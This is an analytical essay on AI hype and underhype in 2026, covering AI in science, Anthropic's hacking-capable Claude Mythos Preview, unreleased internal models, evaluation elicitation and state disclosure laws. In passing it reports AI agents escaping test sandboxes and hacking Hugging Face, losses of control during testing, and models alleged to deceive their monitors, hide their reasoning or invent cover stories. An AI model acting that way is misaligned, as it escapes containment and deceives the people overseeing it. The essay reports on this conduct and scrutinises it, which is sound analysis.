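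Scientists who use AI can be sceptical of such promises. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman discusses two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and the nonprofit FutureHouse's Robin. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, and both systems did in hours work that would normally take a research team weeks or months. Yet Blekhman observes that AI is visible everywhere "except in the productivity statistics". The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine and considers himself a Hassabis "superfan".

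The main difficulty is that a candidate treatment still has to go through trials in people. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times as fast. Making the whole process ten times faster would mean finishing in 1.2 years, but AI can't shorten the five years it takes to learn whether a patient survives that long.

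Executives could reply that AI will also choose better drug candidates. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so if the success rate rose from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments. Better selection seems the most promising route to a large gain, but a successful protein design is weak evidence that AI can achieve it, because a protein can attach to its target perfectly and still do nothing for a patient.

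Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, question whether AI will bring rapid scientific progress. In March 2026, Piper was still asking where the promised progress was in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*. On the evidence available in December 2026, claims that AI will soon cure most diseases are hype, though most of their deadlines are years away.

### Whether executives said too little about mathematics

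In mathematics, executives' forecasts were closer to the truth, but vague. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described a powerful AI that could prove unsolved theorems and said it might arrive as early as 2026. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems able to produce novel insights. Both were right about what AI would do in mathematics, but neither named a problem it would solve, so a modest result would have counted as a success just as much as Navier–Stokes did.

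OpenAI's most modest statement came after the Erdős embarrassment. In a post quoted in Marcus's *Erdosgate*, Bubeck explained that his excitement was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about helping researchers understand existing work. This fairly described what GPT-5 had done. As a forecast for the next year, it would have been serious underhype, because an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture seven months later. But Bubeck was defending an earlier post and did not mention a date.

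OpenAI wrote in May, after the result, that such progress was "not unexpected", but only internal forecasts from 2025 could show that the company had foreseen it and kept quiet. Independent mathematicians underestimated AI too. In 2025 Terence Tao thought it was most useful for tedious work such as literature searches. In April 2026 Bloom listed the unit distance problem among his top ten Erdős problems, and he did not expect AI to solve any of them within a month. Some forecasters have since brought forward their dates for advanced AI because of its progress in mathematics. The general surprise suggests that executives made the same mistake as others more than they hid what they knew.

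### Which of the four claims companies overstate

| Announcement | Correct? | New? | Did the model do most of the work? | Was the credit fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, but the work was searching | No |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as the AI's paper left out related work |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with guidance from staff | Partly, and still in dispute |
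| CRISPR-like system, September 2026 | The function is unknown | In dispute | In dispute | Unclear, as the earlier work was unpublished |

Companies seem to overstate their share of the credit more often than anything else, usually by leaving people out. They have become more careful about correctness, perhaps because mistakes are so easy to expose. After October 2025, OpenAI had outside mathematicians check one major result and a computer check the other. Leaving out earlier researchers is much less embarrassing, since few readers know their papers.

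For judging what AI can do, though, who did which part of the work matters more than who gets the credit. Building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work would still be remarkable for a model, as it would be for a human mathematician. But a model that succeeds only when experts choose its problems and give it the best ideas is less capable than one that works alone, and the finished proof doesn't show how much help the model had. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. If it published them, along with the number of problems its agents failed to solve, everyone else could judge how much the model did.

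## Claude Mythos Preview: whether warnings of danger are sales talk

Companies usually announce what an AI system can do in order to sell it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans for a general release because the model was so good at hacking. The announcement could have been an honest warning, an unusually effective advertisement, or both.

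A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Most attacks on software need both. Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, but the public evidence is much stronger for writing exploits.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a plan to give selected organisations the model so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they put in and $125 for every million the model produced. Although Anthropic was withholding this model from general release, it wrote that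 it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class "at scale", once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

### From the announcement to the interviews

In the announcement, Anthropic stated as a fact that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Its security researchers were more careful in a technical report published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported that outside experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. The figure of thousands, which the announcement presented as a count, was the researchers' estimate. It was reasonable, but it assumed that the unchecked reports were about as reliable as the checked ones, and the researchers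 said they couldn't be certain of this.

The announcement also gave three examples of flaws, including a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. Carlini and colleagues wrote elsewhere that the flaw wasn't critical and would probably be hard to exploit, but the announcement didn't include this.

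The researchers also described the improvement more narrowly. They wrote that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but almost never wrote a working exploit by itself. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to assemble complete attacks had "concerned us most".

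They called that ability a "step-change". Anthropic had used the same phrase in a draft blog post it accidentally leaked about two weeks before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The phrase may have been a talking point, but it is so common in the technology industry that two uses are weak evidence of that.

In interviews, some executives played down the claim and others played it up. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said six days after the launch that Mythos was "not a special model". According to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and Chinese models that anyone can download to do so within a year and a half. Advertisements don't usually call a product ordinary, but telling banks that attackers will soon have the same tool also gives them a reason to buy protection.

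Amodei was bolder when he appeared with Jamie Dimon on 5 May. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him saying that Mythos had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in Firefox and "thousands, probably by now tens of thousands" elsewhere. Later in the conversation he dropped the "probably" and said, "We've identified these tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". He also said that an earlier model had found only about 20 in Firefox. A fair comparison would need the time and money that went into each search, and he didn't give them.

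### Epoch AI's review

The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model still couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

The most thorough public check was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which brought together the available evidence on 11 June. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into a single index and plotted each model's score over time. At the rate of progress since early 2025, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived about seven months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

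The seven-month estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. At the low end, the jump would be no bigger than GPT-5.5's. Many of the scores come from the developers' own documents, and Anthropic built one of the four tests that contributed most to the jump. But the AI Security Institute built another, and found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it.

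Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the older tests had also become too easy to show which of two models is better when both get nearly everything right.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing to find such flaws, and more searching would find more of them even if the new model were no better at it than earlier tools.

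Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite human researchers. The podcaster Rob Wiblin collected Mozilla's monthly figures in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Firefox's security fixes rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with new testing software, and to 423 in April with Mythos Preview. These figures suggest that both the model and the tools around it mattered, though they don't control for spending.

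The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, were much less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better than earlier tools. But several AI tools had already searched curl. If they had caught nearly every flaw, even a perfect tool would have found very few more, so the result is better evidence of the earlier tools' ability than of Mythos Preview's.

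The closest thing to an equal-effort comparison of the two models comes from Anthropic itself. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and counted the crashes it caused. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275, nearly all of them minor, and Mythos Preview caused about 600. Each Mythos run may have cost more, and a crash isn't always a security problem, but the results suggest that the newer model found about twice as many flaws.

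Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. It thought the model's main advantages there were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter, and that these would still save security teams a lot of work. Anthropic's claim of a leap was therefore accurate for exploits but mild hype for finding flaws.

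### The June release and the government's order

On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass questions about hacking and some areas of biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The organisations in Project Glasswing got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

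The release followed the plan Anthropic had published in April, to build safeguards and then sell models of this class. A cynic could still say that Anthropic had spent two months advertising a premium product.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model, wherever they were. The administration feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the head of Amazon had raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cited an Anthropic source who said the government had first telephoned and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Because the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company cut off every customer. The government lifted the restrictions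 on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that it had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### The charge that danger sells

People who think such warnings are sales talk suspect different motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the main suspicions and argues against them. One is that the warnings help sell AI, because a system powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also seem able to do office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular, according to Alexander, is that companies want rules that let only a few large, well-connected firms build AI.

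The suspicion that warnings distract from present harms doesn't fit Mythos Preview well, because hacking is a present harm and Anthropic asked people to start repairing software immediately. The suspicion that warnings are advertising fits better. Anthropic regards banks as important customers, and Lichtenberg notes that the stage appearance with Dimon came after several days of Wall Street announcements from the company. A few weeks earlier, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an emergency meeting of bank chief executives about Mythos, which drew a great deal of attention to the model.

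Critics also recalled GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI developed in 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text, then released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November. *Mythical monster* (*The Economist*, 2026) recalls that Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless by later standards. This precedent is a good reason to be wary of Amodei's warnings, but in 2026 Anthropic could point to particular flaws in widely used programs, which the maintainers confirmed and fixed, whereas OpenAI's concern in 2019 was about what people might do with fluent text.

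*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on a discussion forum for the effective altruism movement, argues that members of the movement repeat AI companies' claims too readily. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. The essay treats the documents that accompany a new model as advertising for investors and customers. Its main example is *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin's explainer from April. Wiblin told his audience that Mythos could turn a Firefox flaw into a successful attack 72 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.6.

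Those figures come from the test in which Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that the test used a copy of part of Firefox without some of its usual defences. According to the essay, nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell from 72 percent to 4.4 percent. If 181 successes were 72 percent of the attempts, there were about 250 attempts, and 4.4 percent of those would be about 11 successes.

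The complaint about selective reporting is fair. Anyone who hears "72 percent" will imagine a model that can break into most browsers, and 4.4 percent describes Mythos Preview's general ability better. But Opus 4.6 scored only about 1 percent with both easy bugs available, so Mythos Preview did better on the harder version of the test than its predecessor did on the easier one. Anthropic also ran the less flattering test and published the result. Most of the selection happened later, when Wiblin chose a figure for a short video. He has since said he wishes he hadn't called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", and puts the chance that its abilities have been overstated at 50/50.

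The essay itself was less careful with a claim that suited its argument. It says an independent analysis found many of the same flaws with much smaller models. That analysis came from AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI security tools, and readers pointed out that AISLE had shown the models the relevant pieces of code. Recognising a flaw in code that has already been picked out is much easier than finding it in millions of lines.

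Claude Mythos Preview plainly worked, since partners and the British government were using it within weeks. This counts against the essay's other suggestion, that Anthropic may have publicised a model that wasn't ready, to build excitement before selling shares to the public. It is harder to dismiss the suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve a large new model to everyone, and so would have given up little by holding it back. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, customers complained that they were running out of capacity, and Amodei acknowledged that the company hadn't planned for such growth.

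### Testing the replies

One reply to the sceptics is that companies do things no advertiser would. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published 244 pages about a model that most people couldn't buy. Another forum user pointed out that Anthropic had also admitted to training mistakes that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Such admissions are good evidence of candour because they make the company look careless, whereas a warning that the model is dangerously capable is weaker evidence because it makes the company look powerful as well as worried.

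Asked in the *Circuit* interview about people who called the warning good marketing, Amodei replied that withholding the model "has hurt us enormously commercially". Anthropic certainly gave up some sales. But in the same answer he said that Mythos had greatly accelerated the company's own research and would do the same for others if Anthropic released it, so withholding it also gave Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. The Bloomberg Originals film of the interview, which features both Amodei and his sister and co-founder Daniela, includes the remark that Anthropic can be more cautious now that it is in "a commercially leading position". The decision may have been expensive, but outsiders have no figures to check this.

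Alexander's first argument is that people with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both now campaign on the subject. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. His resignation arguably helps the argument, since he gave up a job to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo did the same when he left OpenAI, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

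This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the worry. But the survey took place two years earlier and asked about extinction, so it isn't evidence of whether Mythos Preview could do what Anthropic claimed. Independent experts also disagree. Gary Marcus has no stake in the leading companies either, and in *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026) he calls the more extreme predictions "mere speculation". He does worry about AI-assisted crime, though, and wants federal regulation.

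Alexander also argues that company leaders were worried long before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017 he said publicly that he feared an arms race would lead companies to neglect safety. This is strong evidence that he is sincere, because he had no company of his own to promote at the time.

 

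Sincere people can still be wrong about a particular model. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and always insisting that its work was too dangerous to release. Someone with that temperament will warn early, as Amodei did over GPT-2. His history makes deliberate deception less likely but also raises the chance of an honest false alarm.

Alexander's last argument is that these plots would be incredibly stupid if they were real. The events of June support him on regulation. On stage in May, Amodei had said that licensing new models like drugs would be "a cautionary tale", and that he preferred something closer to safety standards for cars. He told Chang that he wanted compulsory testing before release, which Anthropic could afford more easily than a small competitor. Instead, a government order took Anthropic's best products off the market for more than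 two weeks. This doesn't rule out a plan to benefit from regulation, but it gives executives reason to doubt that they can profit from frightening the government.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, AI executives moved from warnings to proposals. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reported that Amodei had published an essay arguing that companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. Altman also argued for pacing development in an interview with Fortune that month. He acknowledged that AI might escape human control and suggested that the leading companies were discussing joint action.

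Amodei's limits depended on the whole industry agreeing to them. A sincere person in a race would set that condition because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. An insincere person would set it too, because the promise requires nothing of them until everyone else accepts it. A joint slowdown could also help the leader by preserving its lead, and Amodei had told Chang that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality". If he was right, this motive can't explain why Altman made a similar proposal, since a slowdown would keep Altman's company in second place.

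The calls would also be a strange way to attract investors. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a shareholder who believes in rapid growth doesn't want to hear that growth should slow. But both companies kept releasing models. Marcus complained that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

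### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Outsiders can directly check some of Anthropic's April claims. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents. Nobody can work out a document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed since April. The researchers promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw, so the deadline for flaws reported by launch day was 20 August. A bluffing company would be foolish to set itself such a test, but 15 documents can't confirm tens of thousands of vulnerabilities.

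A controlled trial would settle how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Testers could give it, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the same budget and the same programs, which no AI tool had searched before. Experts could then grade the reports without knowing which model wrote them. If Mythos Preview found several times as many serious flaws as either of the other models, Anthropic's original claim would be right.

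Motives are harder to establish, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both have issued the April warning. The useful evidence is behaviour likely from only one of them. Internal messages from before the launch could show whether safety or marketing staff first proposed withholding the model, and whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to sell it widely. A company's private test results, including those for models it never releases, could show whether it also reports dangers that make its products look bad.

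If Anthropic delayed a finished model that it had the capacity to sell, while competitors went ahead, that would be more convincing than another essay and hard to call marketing. A public share sale would also help, because readers could then compare the risks in Anthropic's registration statement with what Amodei says in interviews.

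## Unreleased models: what developers know and do not say

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before it began selling a similar model to the public, but companies announce few of the models they train. Some go on sale after weeks or months of internal use, and others never do. Unreleased models are the strongest case for underhype, because an executive can describe the company's products accurately and still leave the audience expecting too little.

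### How far ahead the internal models are

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5, which amazed the public that winter although OpenAI already had a better one.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, provides much better figures. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his charts cover the company's models since 2023, including three it hasn't released. The scores below come from a Chinese account of those charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

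| Month in 2026 | Best public Claude model | Its score | Unreleased model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company therefore had a higher-scoring model six to ten weeks earlier, depending on when in September it tested that model.

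The November gap is larger, and we can estimate its length from the rate of progress. Anthropic's best public score rose from 169.9 on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, to 179.4 five months later, or 1.9 points a month. At that rate, the unreleased model's lead is worth

6.9 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 3.6 months

The unreleased models were improving faster, gaining 10.5 points in roughly three months. At that rate, the lead is only about two months. Both figures are rough because they rest on a handful of scores that Anthropic measured itself, and customers may wait longer than estimated if the company decides not to sell the model.

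A lot can change in two to four months. Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out less than three months apart. In early October, an executive who spoke only about products on sale would have left out a large part of what the company knew.

Some unreleased models are experiments rather than products the company is holding back. In August, Anthropic's risk report described an internal "Model 2" that staff used heavily for programming and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, but Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

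### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The article relies on anonymous accounts from "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the companies.

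| Claim | Who made it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Unnamed sources | Mathematical proofs, and Kaplan's scores for Anthropic |
| The models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | Unnamed sources | Known security incidents show difficulty |
| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story | Unnamed sources | None in the article |
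| Executives may choose profits over safety | Unnamed employees and researchers | None in the article |
| New safety requirements could slow releases | OpenAI spokesperson | None yet |
| Anthropic may slow down or hold back, even at a cost | Anthropic spokesperson | A delay to training one recent model |

Some sources thought the control problem was fixable, and others said the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Neither company denied having much stronger models.

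The claim about power is the easiest to check. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Ten days after the article, Kaplan's figures confirmed that Anthropic had a stronger model, but they gave only limited support for "far more powerful". Its lead of 6.9 points is about one and a half times the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. That suggests a model one or two releases ahead rather than a different kind of machine, although the index may miss some of the difference.

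The claim about control has some support too. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from an isolated testing environment. California later alleged that OpenAI officials had told the state about more than 80 losses of control during testing. These incidents show that the models are hard to contain, but they don't prove that containing them is impossible.

### Whether the leaks could be hype

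Critics suspected that talk of danger helped to sell Mythos Preview. The same suspicion applies to leaks, since many employees own shares. Anthropic had already gone public by then, and OpenAI was preparing to. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* had observed in June that both companies warn of danger, then release bigger models and file to sell shares.

But this would be a strange leak for a press office to arrange, because an unreleased model brings in no subscriptions and the sources also described executives as out of touch with the risks. The November article also undermines two of the companies' messages. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were sound and governments that their models were acceptably safe.

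Selection is a more likely cause of exaggeration. Employees satisfied with their company's precautions have little reason to risk their jobs by talking to a reporter, so two dozen worried sources, even if completely sincere, can't show what most employees think. An anonymous survey of staff would be much better evidence.

### How a test can understate a model's ability

A developer can also understate a model's abilities without knowing it. Test scores depend on elicitation, so if testers allow too few attempts, leave out a useful tool or write poor instructions, a capable model will look weak.

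Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem in a test every time it tries. With one attempt per problem, it will score about 10 percent. If it gets ten independent attempts and needs to succeed only once, its chance on each problem is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The same model could therefore appear in a report with a score of 10 percent or 65 percent. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the result harder to predict. A model with a 20 percent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest would also score 10 percent with one attempt per problem, but only about 45 percent with ten.

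The fairer score depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker finds out immediately whether an exploit works, so nine failures waste little time. Someone following faulty instructions for growing a dangerous virus might lose weeks before discovering the mistake, and might never find out what it was.

A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at a test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. On one set of hacking tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's performance from 5 percent to 100 percent by setting it up better.

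Differences in elicitation can also outweigh the differences between models. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on some research engineering tasks and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have had a poor idea of what either model could do.

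### The case against the companies' safety reports

In 2025 critics used results like these to argue that companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support their safety conclusions. A low score shows that a model failed under the testers' conditions. To conclude that nobody could get dangerous help from the model, a company must also show that its testers tried at least as hard as a determined attacker would. The companies published too little for outsiders to judge whether their testers had.

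The critics also complained that companies reported high scores without explaining why those scores were reassuring. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI placed the model below its threshold for high risk and didn't say which result would have changed that. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but didn't say which tests led to that conclusion.

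No single score can settle whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so experts have to weigh many results, as a company could point out. But the experts could still say in advance which results would worry them. A company could also defend single attempts as a cheap and consistent way to compare models, but that defence is weaker when the question is whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic itself once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries.

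Some reports from 2026 are better. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic asked teams to use the model on long scientific problems and had graders estimate how much work it saved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology results. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no submission scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

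These results are far more informative than a multiple-choice score. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such reports closely, agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold. But the complaint about unexplained thresholds still applied, because the report didn't make clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered" one. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Only days earlier, METR had published an estimate that AI was roughly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic.

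A newer problem is that the tests have become too easy for the models. Anthropic wrote in August that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" and that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 as a result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. Better elicitation doesn't help when a test is too easy, because the score has little room to rise. By late 2026, even a candid developer might not know exactly how capable its best model was.

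### Silence, vagueness and false reassurance

A company may have good reasons to stay silent about something it knows, but its silence misleads people less if they know that something is missing. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but the redactions would also protect the company's lead.

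Silence towards a regulator is harder to defend. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI published a lot about one incident and little about the others.

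A statement is vague when it is too loose to check. A safety threshold with no stated trigger is vague in the same way as Altman's forecast that agents "may" join the workforce. The company appears to have committed itself, but can decide later what the commitment meant.

False reassurance means telling people that a model lacks an ability, or is under control, when that is false. Bonta accuses OpenAI of this too, alleging that its safety promises were deceptive because it knew its models disobeyed instructions and tried to deceive the software monitoring them. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. To prove deliberate deception, the state would need internal records showing what OpenAI knew when it made each promise.

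Meta's hacking tests fit none of these groups. Its reassurance that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be true, but the tests were too weak to justify it. The next reassurance based on the same kind of test may be wrong.

### From an open letter to disclosure laws

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that the companies had "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems" and only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked companies not to punish staff who raised concerns, and to set up an anonymous way to report them. Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who signed by name, while four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The letter didn't describe the undisclosed information, so it was evidence of a lack of disclosure but not of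 any particular secret ability.

California has since made part of that disclosure compulsory. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An executive who told an interviewer that a model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, while knowing that it could, would probably break this law. The law doesn't cover exaggerated claims about how soon AI will replace accountants, because job loss isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

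SB 53 does much less to stop developers from staying silent about unreleased models. Large developers must publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to others, but not when they use it only inside the company. For internal use, they must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment they make. Officials may therefore learn about an unreleased model's dangers when the public doesn't. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it doesn't protect them for giving interviews to news outlets such as Axios.

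The definition of a frontier model may be the law's biggest weakness. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as New York's law. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models may escape rules that legislators wrote for such systems. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower, which is some evidence that it isn't trying to exploit the gap.

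From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the annual independent audits it requires of large frontier developers don't begin until 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits. Audits could do more against underhype than a ban on misleading statements, because an auditor can ask about things a company has never mentioned.

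### Figures the companies chose to publish

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gave the company's results on a measure that laboratories normally keep secret. No law required OpenAI to publish them. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

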